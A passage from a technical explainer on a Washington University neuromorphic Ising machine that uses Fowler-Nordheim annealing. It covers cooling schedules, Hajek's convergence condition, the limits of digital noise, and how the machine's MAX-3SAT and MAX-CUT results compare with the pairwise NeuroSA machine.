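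Their method can work on clauses directly, by counting how many parts of each clause are true. If none are true, flipping any of the clause's variables will satisfy it. If one is true, flipping that part's variable will make the clause false. If two or more are true, no single flip can make the clause false. An eleven-variable clause then needs one row in the circuit instead of up to 2,047. The Washington University machine cannot simply adopt this shortcut, because its neurons rely on a product that changes sign at every flip, and a clause with two true parts stays true when one of them changes.

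Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the counting method on a chip made with memristors, components that store a value as an electrical resistance. The chip solved a 3-SAT problem with 14 variables and 64 clauses, while an ordinary computer chose which variable to flip. Their results for larger problems came from simulation.

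## What does Fowler-Nordheim annealing do, and is it quantum computing?

Fowler-Nordheim annealing lowers the temperature according to a formula for quantum tunneling, in which electrons leak through a thin insulating barrier. The Washington University study used ordinary digital hardware to calculate the temperature from this formula, so it involved no quantum computing. Using a real tunneling device would not have made it quantum computing either, because the device would only have set the temperature.

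### The acceptance rule

In the usual form of simulated annealing, the computer accepts a change that raises the energy by $\Delta E$ with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta E/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The table gives this probability for two sizes of uphill move:

| Temperature | Energy rises by 4 | Energy rises by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

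Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the height of the hill.

The noisy threshold in the previous section is the same rule in another form. The computer accepts a move if $e^{-\Delta E/T}$ is greater than a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and taking logarithms turns this into

$$\Delta E < T \ln(1/u).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which spin is about to flip, so a machine can prepare it in advance and then only has to compare two numbers. At a temperature of 2, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives a threshold of 4.6, so the machine accepts a rise of 4, but a draw of 0.2 gives a threshold of 3.2, so it rejects the same rise. Over many draws, the threshold exceeds 4 about 14% of the time, matching the table.

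Ahsan and colleagues compare the threshold with $S$, which is half the energy change, so their temperature $\tau$ corresponds to $T/2$. They also include a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and a second constant that multiplies the acceptance probability. For the main MAX-3SAT tests, they set the average of the noise to −0.0837, which implies a factor of about 0.4. A flip that leaves the energy unchanged is then accepted about 40% of the time, and while the temperature is high, even a flip that lowers the energy can be rejected.

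### Electrons leaking through a barrier

In 1928, Ralph Fowler and Lothar Nordheim published their theory of how strong electric fields pull electrons out of metals. An electron in a conductor normally lacks the energy to cross an insulator, but quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of appearing on the far side if the barrier is thin enough. A strong field tilts the barrier, leaving a thinner section to cross, so the current rises very steeply with the voltage.

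Many flash-memory chips use this effect to store data. A high voltage drives electrons through a thin layer of oxide onto a "floating gate", a conductor surrounded by insulation. Once the voltage is gone, the field is too weak to pull many electrons back, so the charge can stay in place for years.

The leak can also serve as a kind of clock. As electrons escape, the voltage falls, which weakens the field and slows the leak. The current is proportional to $V^2e^{-b/V}$, where $V$ is the voltage and $b$ depends on the barrier. The voltage therefore follows

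$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -aV^2e^{-b/V} \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{d}{dt}\,e^{b/V} = ab \;\Rightarrow\; V = \frac{b}{\ln(K + abt)},$$

where $a$ is another constant of the device and $K$ depends on the starting voltage. The quantity $e^{b/V}$ grows at a steady rate, so $V$ falls as one over the logarithm of time.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ON-OFF neuromorphic ISING machines using Fowler-Nordheim annealers*, use the same equation with temperature in place of voltage. They set $K$ to 1, which corresponds to an infinite starting voltage, and get the schedule that the higher-order machine also uses:

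$$\tau(t) = \frac{\tau_0}{\ln(1 + t/C)}.$$

A real device would begin partway along this curve because its starting voltage is finite. The formula is appealing because convergence theorems for simulated annealing require cooling about this slow.

Chakrabartty's group had worked with tunneling devices for years before applying them to optimization. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on self-powered timekeeping, a 2020 paper on a data logger for sensors, and a 2022 paper on an array of artificial synapses. In the timekeeping device, electrons leak one at a time through a barrier, and the remaining voltage indicates how much time has passed.

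### NeuroSA, the pairs-only predecessor

The 2025 paper introduced NeuroSA. Each spin in this machine has two neurons, an ON neuron that fires to change the spin from −1 to +1 and an OFF neuron that fires to change it back. Both neurons add up the spikes they receive from other pairs and compare the total with the same noisy threshold.

A strong connection makes the two neurons fire alternately. When the ON neuron fires, its total drops by a large amount and the OFF neuron's total rises by the same amount. The ON neuron then cannot fire again until the OFF neuron has.

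Chen and colleagues first tried NeuroSA on a 10-node MAX-CUT problem with two best solutions that are mirror images of each other. The search settled near one solution, explored nearby states, and occasionally moved to the other. It stayed near each solution longer as the temperature fell.

They then ran NeuroSA on networks with 800 to 10,000 nodes from the Gset, a standard MAX-CUT collection. They ran each network five times, using the same settings throughout. After 100 million steps, every result was between 98.9% and 100% of the best known cut. They extended the run to 100 billion steps for a few networks, but NeuroSA still did not beat any of the records. Each additional link in the cut took longer to find than the last, and the final improvement could take up most of the run.

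NeuroSA did beat some earlier results on a second kind of problem, the maximum independent set, which means finding the largest group of nodes in which no two share a link. On networks with 10 to 5,000 nodes, its results ranged from 94.4% to 111% of the previous best. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing the target by a single node, which is a large percentage of a small set. The 11% margin at the top may partly reflect weak earlier results, because the target values came from NeuroBench, a recent benchmark suite that has had much less attention than the Gset, which dates from 2003.

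The paper also compared logarithmic, $1/t$ and exponential cooling schedules, with exponential, Gaussian or uniform noise, on the 800-node network that the later study used. Logarithmic cooling with exponential noise gave the results that clustered most tightly around the record. Some other combinations gave much worse solutions.

Exponential noise, which $\ln(1/u)$ produces, is preferable to Gaussian noise because it makes large uphill moves more often. It exceeds four times its standard deviation about 2% of the time, whereas Gaussian noise centered on zero does so about 0.003% of the time, far too rarely for the rule of simulated annealing. The evidence on the shape of the cooling curve is less clear, because a schedule's constants also matter and the comparison covers only one network.

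#### The SpiNNaker2 version

Chen and colleagues also ran NeuroSA on SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic chip that can host more than 152,000 programmable neurons. Five of the authors have ties to SpiNNcloud Systems, the company behind the platform. The chip's solutions were at least as good as an ordinary processor's, and it used less energy on three 800-node problems.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether running several copies at once helps. Five searches of 100 million steps gave more tightly clustered results than one search of 500 million. But the team averaged the five results before plotting them, and averaging narrows a distribution even when the individual searches are no better. A fairer test would compare the best of the five with the single long run.

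SpiNNaker2 is not ideal for the method. NeuroSA assumes that a spike reaches every connected neuron before another neuron fires, but a large chip takes time to route spikes and can lose some of them. According to Chen and colleagues, such errors do little harm early in a run. Later, spikes are rare enough that each has time to arrive.

### How fast the machine cools

For the main MAX-3SAT tests, Ahsan and colleagues set $\tau_0$ to 0.15625 and $C$ to 80,000. The clock $t$ started at 1 and advanced by 0.002 per step, for up to 100 million steps. They used these settings for every problem size. NeuroSA's 2025 experiments used the same $C$ and twice the $\tau_0$.

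The temperatures below follow from those settings. The last column uses the 0.4 factor and applies to a flip that leaves one more clause unsatisfied, which is the smallest uphill move in a MAX-3SAT problem. Such a flip raises the energy by 8, so $S$ is 4.

| Steps | Clock, $t$ | Temperature, $\tau$ | Pure $1/t$ cooling | Chance of accepting one more broken clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 40% |
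| 1 million | 2,001 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 21% |
| 10 million | 20,001 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.13% |
| 100 million | 200,001 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 5 in a million billion |

For most of this range, the temperature falls roughly as $1/t$ rather than visibly logarithmically. When $t$ is far below $C$, $\ln(1+t/C)$ is almost equal to $t/C$, so the temperature is close to $\tau_0C/t$, or $12{,}500/t$. This is calculated from the stated settings; the team doesn't report it. The actual temperature is only about 1% above the $1/t$ curve after a million steps and 12% above it after 10 million. $t$ doesn't reach $C$ until about 40 million steps.

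After that, the logarithm makes the cooling much slower. Halving the final temperature of 0.125 would lengthen the run from 100 million steps to about 450 million, and halving it again would take about 6 billion steps.

The first million steps are close to a random walk. At the start, the search accepts about 40% of flips, whether they fix a clause or break one. After a million steps, it accepts about 75% of flips that fix a clause and 21% of those that break one. The preprint's remark that the early search mainly moves downhill in energy is about a MAX-CUT run, which may have had different settings.

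By the time the logarithmic slowdown sets in, uphill moves have almost stopped. At 40 million steps the temperature is 0.23, and a flip that breaks one more clause is accepted about once in 130 million tries. The search can still move through flips that leave the energy unchanged, because the temperature does not affect them.

Most of the chip tests used a much smaller $\tau_0$, 0.0005, and varied the clock speed. In one set, each run lasted 32,000 clock cycles. At the eight speeds tested, $t$ would have reached between 129 and 16,385, so these runs stayed within about 10% of $1/t$ cooling throughout.

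It is therefore hard to attribute the study's results to the logarithmic shape. The comparison with NeuroSA is fair because both use the same schedule, but it doesn't show how much the schedule contributed. A run with plain $1/t$ cooling and the same starting temperature would be a useful check.

With the 0.4 factor, the reversed-sign threshold in the preprint's pseudocode becomes $\tau \ln(2.5u)$, which is positive for 60% of draws. A machine that followed the pseudocode could then make some uphill moves on MAX-3SAT, though only during about the first 1.5 million steps. After that it could still make sideways moves, which can carry a search a long way on satisfiability problems. So the good results don't rule out the reversed rule as firmly as they would without the factor. The equations for NeuroSA use the sign from the derivation, which is a better reason to think the reversal is a slip.

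### Why this is not quantum computing

In a quantum annealer, each spin is a qubit, which can be in a combination of its two states. The machine starts with the qubits in a combination of all possible settings and gradually strengthens the influence of the problem. In principle, the system can tunnel through a barrier between two solutions rather than go over it. Chen and colleagues write that quantum annealing can in theory guarantee the best solution, but that engineers cannot yet scale it to large problems.

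The Washington University machine has no qubits. Each spin is always either +1 or −1, and the search moves from one definite setting to the next. It has to pass through worse settings to leave a dead end, as in the cube example from the first section.

The name is confusing because there are two kinds of barrier. In Fowler-Nordheim tunneling, an electron passes through a physical layer of insulator. The other barriers are the hills between solutions in the optimization problem, which the machine climbs over with the help of noise. Even with a real tunneling device, only the temperature would come from a quantum effect. Flash drives also rely on tunneling without being quantum computers.

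In the study, even the tunneling was simulated. On the ordinary processor, a program calculated the thresholds from the formula. For the FPGA, a Python program generated 16-bit noise samples that followed the cooling schedule and sent one to the chip per clock cycle. "Quantum-inspired" would be a fair description of NeuroSA, which grew out of a 2023 workshop group with that phrase in its title. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an Ising machine of this kind could anneal using mechanisms other than Fowler-Nordheim tunneling.

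### What a physical device might add

Ahsan and colleagues say that they could have used their existing tunneling devices, but only with analog-to-digital converters of more than 16 bits. The temperature range in the MAX-3SAT tests helps to explain why. A 16-bit converter distinguishes 65,536 levels. If those levels were evenly spaced from zero to the starting temperature of 12,500, they would be 0.19 apart, which is more than the final temperature of 0.125. A designer could skip the hottest part of the schedule, where the search is nearly random, but the late part would still need fine control. In the NeuroSA experiments, lower precision led to worse solutions.

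The device also has a physical limit, because charge leaves it one electron at a time and the voltage therefore falls in small jumps. Ahsan and colleagues suggest a larger device or an adjustable voltage as remedies, and note that the time scale of the decay can be tuned to match the schedule.

A physical annealer would not save much if it only replaced the logarithm, because the whole machine can share one temperature, which a digital circuit can easily calculate or look up in a table. Randomness is more demanding because each neuron needs its own random threshold, and the group notes in both papers that generating high-quality noise takes considerable energy. To reduce this demand, the FPGA design stores recent noise samples and reuses them for different spins over successive cycles. The group hopes to get the random numbers from the same single-electron events that make the voltage fall,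 but describes this as future work.

*Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction Ising Machine* (Iftakher, Levices and colleagues, 2025) describes a small machine built by another group. The machine stores the couplings between spins in a grid of memristors and gets its noise from a magnetic tunnel junction, a tiny magnetic component that heat flips at random between two states. The voltage that reads the memristors also biases the junction, and a higher voltage makes the junction less random. Raising the voltage during a run therefore cools the search with almost no extra circuitry.

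The prototype solved a 24-node MAX-CUT problem after about 7,000 spin updates, in three trials with three different junctions. It also colored a 10-node network with three colors so that no two linked nodes had the same color. A month later, the memristors had drifted only slightly and could still solve the coloring problem, though software replaced the junction in that test.

This mechanism differs from the leaking charge in a Fowler-Nordheim device. The operator controls the temperature through a voltage and so still has to choose a schedule. The prototype also handles only single-spin and pairwise terms, and it updates one spin at a time through a single junction. Iftakher and colleagues found large differences between junctions. Some needed pulses of several microseconds, while one worked with pulses of 130 nanoseconds. A larger machine with a junction for every spin would need to compensate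 for that variation, which a digital noise generator avoids.

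## Is the machine guaranteed to find the best answer?

In WashU's announcement, Shantanu Chakrabartty says, "After six months, something useful will show up." The announcement also promises "guaranteed success", in contrast to supercomputer runs that can take a year and produce nothing. In the preprint, Ahsan and colleagues make a different claim, called asymptotic convergence, which is that the machine converges on a ground state as the number of steps grows without limit.

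The guarantee holds for an idealized machine that cools slowly enough and has unlimited time. The study's machine cooled much faster than the underlying theorem allows, so the theorem would not cover the tested runs even if they had continued forever.

### The theorems behind the claim

The preprint has no convergence proof of its own. It relies on the machine being equivalent to simulated annealing, for which mathematicians proved convergence in the 1980s. *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images* (Geman and Geman, 1984) gave one of the first proofs. It treats the pixels of an image like the atoms of a physical system, and shows that annealing converges if the temperature falls slowly enough, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

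Bruce Hajek found the exact condition in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). Suppose the temperature at step $n$ is

$$T(n) = \frac{c}{\ln(1+n)}.$$

The probability of being in a ground state then tends to 1 if and only if $c$ is at least the depth of the deepest trap that is not a ground state. A trap is a local minimum, and its depth is the smallest climb in energy needed to reach a lower-energy state.

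For example, suppose a problem has seven settings in a row, and each move goes one place left or right:

| Setting | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Depth of trap | 2 | – | 4 | – | ground state | – | 3 |

The search has to climb from 3 to 5 before it can drop from A to C, so A has depth 2. To get from C to somewhere lower, it has to climb from 2 to 6, so C has depth 4. G has depth 3. C is the deepest trap, so the theorem requires $c$ to be at least 4. Depth is different from quality. A is the worst of the three solutions and the easiest to leave.

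The condition comes from adding up chances of escape. With this schedule, the chance of climbing out of a trap of depth $d$ at step $n$ is roughly

$$e^{-d/T(n)} \approx n^{-d/c}.$$

If $c$ is 4, the chance of leaving C at step $n$ is about $1/n$. Those chances add up to about 14 over the first million steps and 21 over the first billion, and the total grows without limit, so the search always gets out eventually. If $c$ is 2, the chance is about $1/n^2$, and the chances after step 1,000 add up to only 0.001, so a search still in C by then will probably stay there forever.

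Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) use this argument to explain Hajek's theorem in their review, *Simulated Annealing*. The general version of the theorem covers cooling curves of any shape and requires the sum of $e^{-d/T(n)}$ over all steps to be infinite, where $d$ is the depth of the deepest trap. Cooling in proportion to $1/n$ always fails this test, however hot the search starts.

### No deadline

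The theorem describes what happens in the limit, not how long a search will take. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give a bound on the chance that a search has not yet visited a ground state after $t$ steps. If $c$ is larger than the depth of the deepest trap, that chance is at most $A/t^a$, where $A$ and $a$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. If $a$ were 0.1, making the bound ten times smaller would take ten billion times as many steps. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis add that the constants in such estimates are often much larger than the number of possible settings, so the analysis cannot show that annealing is better than checking every setting.

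Much cruder methods have a guarantee too. A program that picks settings at random and remembers the best one will find a ground state with a probability that tends to 1 over time. For a problem with 250 variables and a single solution, this would take about $10^{75}$ guesses on average. Checking every setting in order would find the solution within a fixed number of steps, but that number is also far too large to be practical. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that, for very long times, a random walk that ignores the energy has a better bound than annealing, because its chance of failure shrinks exponentially. They conclude that such long-run results are largely irrelevant to practice.

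Ahsan and colleagues apply the same guarantee to NeuroSA, the machine they set out to beat. When NeuroSA failed to satisfy every clause within 100 million steps, they wrote that it would eventually do so. So the guarantee does not explain why one machine did better than the other.

There is also a problem, maximum matching, that annealing provably cannot solve quickly, although other methods can. The task is to form as many pairs of linked nodes in a network as possible, using each node at most once. According to Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, Sasaki and Hajek proved in 1988 that when nodes can have any number of links, no annealing-type algorithm solves every case in expected time polynomial in the size of the network. When the number of links per node is limited, annealing solves the problem in polynomial time, but more slowly than other known algorithms.

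### Do the study's settings meet the condition?

Chen and colleagues stated the condition in their NeuroSA paper, where they define $c$ as the largest depth of any local minimum. But in both of the group's papers, the corresponding number in the cooling formula, $\tau_0$, is an adjustable setting. The condition is met if $\tau_0$ is at least as large as $c$, and not otherwise. The other two settings, $C$ and the clock speed, affect how soon the logarithmic slowdown begins but not whether the condition is met.

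For this comparison, depth has to be measured in $S$, which is half the change in energy. Breaking one more clause in a MAX-3SAT problem raises $S$ by 4, so any trap is at least 4 deep. With the weights in the preprint's supplement, losing one link in MAX-CUT raises $S$ by 0.5.

| Test | $\tau_0$ | Shallowest possible trap | Trap divided by $\tau_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3SAT on the processor | 0.15625 | 4 | 26 |
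| MAX-3SAT on the chip, most tests | 0.0005 | 4 | 8,000 |
| MAX-CUT on the chip, 800-node G15 network | 0.000375 | 0.5 | 1,333 |

The condition would require the last column to be 1 or less, even for a problem whose traps were all as shallow as possible. At these settings, only problems without traps would meet it, and a search could solve those without accepting a worse move. The study's hard MAX-3SAT problems are very unlikely to be free of traps.

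According to the supplement, the team set $\tau_0 C$ for most of the chip tests slightly above the largest energy change they saw in a few trial steps. This is a reasonable way to choose a starting temperature, since the machine starts at about $\tau_0 C$. For the MAX-3SAT tests on the chip, $\tau_0 C$ is 40. But only $\tau_0$ matters for the theorem, and it is 80,000 times smaller.

The shortfall has a large effect on long runs. Suppose a processor working on a 250-variable problem is in a trap after 100 million steps and keeps running forever on the same schedule. The probability that it would ever again accept a flip that breaks a clause is at most about 7 in a million, which is the sum of the acceptance chances for all 250 spins over all later steps. It could still make sideways moves, but those cannot get it out of the trap.

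### What it would take to meet the condition

The team could meet the condition by raising $\tau_0$, but the machine would then take much longer to cool. The table below shows how long the machine would take to cool to a temperature of 0.5 at 100 million steps per second, using the plain schedule $\tau_0/\ln n$ with $\tau_0$ equal to the depth of the deepest trap. The study's processor runs passed that temperature after about 15 million steps.

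| Deepest trap | $\tau_0$ | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clause | 4 | 3,000 | 30 microseconds |
| 3 clauses | 12 | 26 billion | 4 minutes |
| 4 clauses | 16 | 79 trillion | 9 days |
| 5 clauses | 20 | 240 quadrillion | 75 years |
| 6 clauses | 24 | 700 quintillion | 220,000 years |

Each additional clause of depth multiplies the time by about 3,000. By this measure, six months would be enough for traps four clauses deep but not five. Cooling to 0.5 does not guarantee success, and the search might find the best solution much earlier. The table shows how steeply the time needed for a valid guarantee rises with depth.

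The preprint does not report how deep the traps in its test problems are. Measuring that depth for a large problem would require mapping much of the energy landscape, so a user would normally not know which row applies.

### Why digital noise has a limit

Even with a large enough $\tau_0$, a digital machine would differ from the ideal one in the proof. The ideal machine can accept an uphill move of any size at any temperature, because the threshold, $\tau \ln(1/u)$, grows without limit as the random number $u$ approaches zero. Large uphill moves do become extremely rare.

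The tiny constant inside the preprint's logarithm, $\epsilon$, imposes an upper limit. Leaving out the constant that scales the acceptance probability, a neuron can fire if

$$S < -\tau \ln(u+\epsilon).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $u$ is zero, where it equals $\tau\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so the machine cannot accept any move with a larger $S$. As the temperature falls, this limit eventually drops below the smallest uphill move, and from then on the machine cannot climb. The escape chances in Hajek's condition become exactly zero, so they cannot add up to infinity.

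Ahsan and colleagues write that the hardware's resolution determines $\epsilon$, but they do not give its value. If $\epsilon$ were 1/65,536, the resolution of a 16-bit number, the limit would be about 11 times the temperature. Breaking one more clause would then be impossible below a temperature of 0.36. In the 32,000-clock-cycle chip tests, runs at all eight cooling speeds would have ended below that temperature.

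Using more bits delays the problem but doesn't remove it. On a processor working with 64-bit numbers, random numbers typically come in multiples of $2^{-53}$. If $\epsilon$ were that small, the limit would be about 37 times the temperature, and clause-breaking moves would end at a temperature of around 0.11. The main processor runs stopped at 0.125, so the limit might not have affected them, but it would affect a run that continued for much longer.

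The proof also assumes a fresh random number for every decision, while the chip reuses each noise sample for several spins. Hajek's theorem applies to a search that tries one randomly chosen move at a time, without color groups or an arbiter. These differences may well leave the depth condition intact, but a proof for this machine would have to account for them.

### Longer runs on G15

The supplement includes a test of what extra time achieves. The team ran the chip on three MAX-CUT networks at three cooling speeds, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs that matched the best known cut:

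| Steps per run | G4 | G11 | G15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.3% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 million | 25.4% | 49.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 million | 55.4% | 99.8% | 6.7% |

Slower cooling helped a lot on G4 and G11. On G15, a hundred times as many steps raised the number of successful runs from 53 in 1,000 to 67, a difference small enough to be chance. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that longer runs do not improve the success rate on G15, and they connect this with NeuroSA's slow progress near the record.

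Restarting with many short runs would have been a much better use of the time than one long run. If each short run has an independent 5.3% chance of success, a hundred of them have a 99.6% chance of at least one success. A single long run takes the same number of steps and succeeded 6.7% of the time. Even on G4, where slower cooling helped, a hundred short runs would almost certainly include a success, while one long run succeeded 55.4% of the time.

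These results do not contradict Hajek's theorem, because the runs did not come close to meeting its conditions. At every speed, the clock ended at about 301, far below the 80,000 at which the logarithm begins to matter. All the runs followed the same $1/t$ curve to within 0.2%, from a temperature of about 30 down to 0.1 on G15, and differed only in how long they took. They therefore did not test truly logarithmic cooling, but they do show that on at least one of the study's own problems, a machine of this kind can run a hundred times longer with little or no benefit.

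### Why the ability to escape still matters

Chen and colleagues reason that a machine that reproduces the best form of annealing should give high-quality solutions across different runs, even when the runs are finite. They contrast it with analog machines that need their noise tuned by experiment and have no theoretical assurance of reaching a ground state. Ahsan and colleagues make the same case for the higher-order machine and point to its consistency across runs.

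Some theory supports this. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example from Hajek in which a problem consists of $N$ identical, independent parts with three states each. With a well-chosen fixed temperature, the expected time to find the best setting grows only polynomially with $N$, although there are $3^N$ settings. This is better than repeatedly starting from a random setting and accepting only improvements, because each such attempt has to get every part right at once. A search that can also accept worse settings can correct one part while mostly keeping the others. But the temperature in this example is constant, and the review found no convincing theoretical argument that gradual cooling works better.

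Annealing can also work well without satisfying Hajek's condition. In a large study summarized by Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, Johnson and colleagues lowered the temperature by a fixed percentage at each step, which is much too fast to meet the condition. For dividing a network into two parts, annealing produced solutions up to about 5% better than those from the best traditional methods. On the traveling salesman problem, it did better than simple local searches but consistently worse than the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, a specialized method.

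Chakrabartty's prediction about six months is therefore plausible as a practical expectation. "Something useful" is a much weaker promise than the best solution. Even a random setting satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses in a MAX-3SAT problem on average, and a machine that restarts often and keeps its best result will very probably do much better than that in six months. This expectation is based on the machine's performance in tests, because the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee any result within six months.

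## Does it find better solutions than a machine limited to pairs?

It does on MAX-3SAT problems. In tests by Ahsan and colleagues, the higher-order machine satisfied every clause in nearly all runs on problems with up to 250 variables. NeuroSA, which worked on the same problems rewritten as pairs, often left a few clauses unsatisfied. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the preprint leaves out some details of the NeuroSA runs that could matter a lot. The team did not run NeuroSA on problems with longer clauses.

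All the tests below ran as programs on an ordinary processor, and most measure time in steps of the search rather than seconds.

### A small XOR-SAT problem

The team started with the 10-variable parity problem described earlier. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving systems of equations, solves even large parity problems quickly. They are hard for Ising machines because the energy landscape has many separate hollows, like an egg carton. A setting with almost the lowest energy can differ from a true solution in many spins.

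Rewriting the problem as pairs for NeuroSA doubles the spins from 10 to 20, which raises the number of possible settings from 1,024 to 1,048,576. Only one setting of the extra spins fits each solution, so solutions are about a thousand times rarer. Both machines had the same cooling schedule and starting spins. Sharing a schedule is reasonable here because this conversion keeps the original penalty for violating a condition.

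To picture the two searches, the team counted how often each spin neuron had fired recently, then reduced these counts to three coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. On the plot, the higher-order machine moves quickly to a ground state, while NeuroSA wanders for a long time first. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the wandering to its larger search space.

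The plot is more an illustration than a measurement, because it shows one path per machine on one problem and the preprint gives no step counts. The two paths also come from different sets of neurons, so their lengths on the plot are not directly comparable.

### Graph coloring on G15

The next test compared the higher-order machine with and without graph coloring on G15, the 800-node MAX-CUT network whose best known split cuts 3,050 links. A random split cuts about 2,330 on average. The uncolored version used the arbiter, which allows at most one flip per step. MAX-CUT has only pairwise terms, so this comparison tests coloring and not higher-order terms.

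Coloring gave an early lead because many spins pass at once while the temperature is high, and the arbiter discards all but one of them. Later, both versions approached 3,050, with the coloring version steadily ahead by about 500,000 time units. The preprint calls the units arbitrary. If each is one step, the lead is half a percent of a run of 100 million steps.

Ahsan and colleagues explain that the late search is mostly a random walk with an occasional escape from a trap. It has no preferred direction, so making many flips at once helps much less. On this evidence, coloring saves a fixed amount of time near the start and does little to shorten the slow final stage. The preprint shows only one run of each version, though, and the gap could vary from run to run.

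(The preprint describes G15 as planar, which would mean that someone could draw it without any links crossing. It cannot be planar in that sense, because a planar network with 800 nodes has at most 2,394 links. The slip matters a little, since ordinary algorithms can solve MAX-CUT exactly and efficiently on planar networks.)

### MAX-3SAT

For the main comparison, the team used the first four satisfiable problems at each of four sizes from SATLIB, a public collection of satisfiability problems. They ran each problem 100 times from random starting spins, for up to 100 million steps. The problems have a little over four clauses per variable, which puts them in the hardest range, where random problems change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

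A random assignment gives a baseline for the percentages in the results. It satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average, because a clause with three variables fails for only one of its eight combinations of values. In the largest problems, that leaves about 133 of the 1,065 clauses unsatisfied.

Ahsan and colleagues report how often each machine reached five levels of quality. The table translates those levels into the largest number of clauses that a run could leave unsatisfied:

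| Variables | Clauses | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 430 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 175 | 753 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 1,065 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For the smallest problems, all five levels mean the same thing, because missing a single clause already brings the score down to 98.9%.

NeuroSA always satisfied at least 99% of the clauses. On the largest problems, it left at most 10 unsatisfied, far fewer than a random assignment would leave. But it satisfied every clause in every run only on the 20-variable problems. On larger problems, its success rate fell sharply as the target approached 100%.

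The higher-order machine's success rate hardly changed between the 99.2% and 100% levels. Without coloring, it occasionally failed to satisfy every clause on the 250-variable problems, but with coloring it consistently satisfied them all.

The team also recorded how many steps each run needed to satisfy 95% of the clauses and then all of them. They reported the median, counting a failed run as the full 100 million steps. For satisfying all the clauses, NeuroSA's median was close to that limit at every size above 20 variables, so roughly half of its runs or more either failed or succeeded very late. This way of counting makes NeuroSA look faster than it was, because the failed runs would have needed more steps.

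When NeuroSA did succeed, it took more than ten times as many steps as the higher-order machine according to the main text, or almost ten times as many according to a figure caption. Coloring made a much smaller difference to speed, saving roughly a tenth of the total steps.

With 400 runs per size, luck in individual runs cannot explain a gap this large. But four problems per size is a small sample, and random problems of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. If one problem in ten were unusually hard for the higher-order machine, a sample of four would include none of the hard ones about two-thirds of the time.

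### Why the extra spins get in the way

The conversion used for MAX-3SAT adds one extra spin, $a$, to each clause. The table shows the energy of a single clause before and after conversion:

| True parts of the clause | Original energy | Converted, a = +1 | Converted, a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 2 |

If two parts of the clause are true and a flip makes one of them false, the clause still holds and its original energy does not change. In the converted version, the same flip leaves the energy unchanged if $a$ is −1 but raises it by 4 if $a$ is +1, as much as breaking the clause would. The dependence on $a$ is reversed when a flip takes the clause from two true parts to three, which raises the energy by 4 if $a$ is −1.

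Each variable in the largest problems appears in about 13 clauses. If five of those clauses have two true parts and their extra spins are in random positions, the chance that none of the five penalizes a given flip is only 1 in 32. The search can flip the extra spins first, but that takes more steps, and the energy is no guide to which way to flip them.

Flips that leave the energy unchanged are important late in a run, when the machine accepts almost no uphill moves. The higher-order machine can still move between settings of equal energy until it reaches one from which it can lower its energy. NeuroSA cannot take many of the same routes.

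Hizzani, Heittmann and colleagues (2023) found independent evidence for this effect in *Memristor-based hardware and algorithms for higher-order Hopfield optimization solver*. They compared the original and pairwise energy landscapes of 100 3-SAT problems with 50 variables, using Rosenberg's conversion. In the original form, single flips linked many settings of equal energy into large valleys. In the pairwise form, these valleys broke up into many disconnected ones at low temperatures. The connections returned at higher temperatures, but Hizzani and colleagues note that the low-temperature behavior determines whether a search settles on a solution. They also found that lowering the pairwise energy did not reliably satisfy more clauses, because some of the reduction came from adjusting the extra spins.

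### Was the comparison fair?

Ahsan and colleagues chose NeuroSA because it uses the same kind of annealing as their machine. They reasoned that if both used the same schedule and starting conditions, different settings could not cause a difference in results. They also kept one schedule for all problem sizes to show that the method does not need retuning for each size. Chen and colleagues had said that one of NeuroSA's strengths was getting good results without tuning for individual problems, so running it untuned is a reasonable test of that claim.

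But the same temperature schedule affects the two machines differently. With the weights printed in the supplement, the penalty for breaking a clause is half as large in NeuroSA, the pairwise machine, so at the same temperature NeuroSA is twice as hot relative to the penalty. After 10 million steps, the higher-order machine accepts a flip that breaks one more clause about 0.13% of the time, compared with about 2.3% for NeuroSA.

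Doubling NeuroSA's weights would remove this difference. The temperature falls roughly in inverse proportion to time for much of the run, so NeuroSA would then reach the same stage of cooling in about half as many steps. That factor of two is too small to explain a tenfold gap. NeuroSA also had time to cool. By the end of the run, it would accept a clause-breaking flip only about 4 times in 100 million tries.

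However, the best schedule for NeuroSA could differ in other ways. According to the preprint's list of contributions, Ahsan optimized the higher-order machine's performance using coloring and the annealing schedule. The list includes no similar effort for NeuroSA on these problems. Comparing both machines' best results over a range of schedules would settle the question.

#### What counts as a step

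A bigger uncertainty is whether the NeuroSA runs also used the arbiter, which lets the uncolored higher-order machine test every spin at each step. The preprint describes this procedure only for the higher-order machine.

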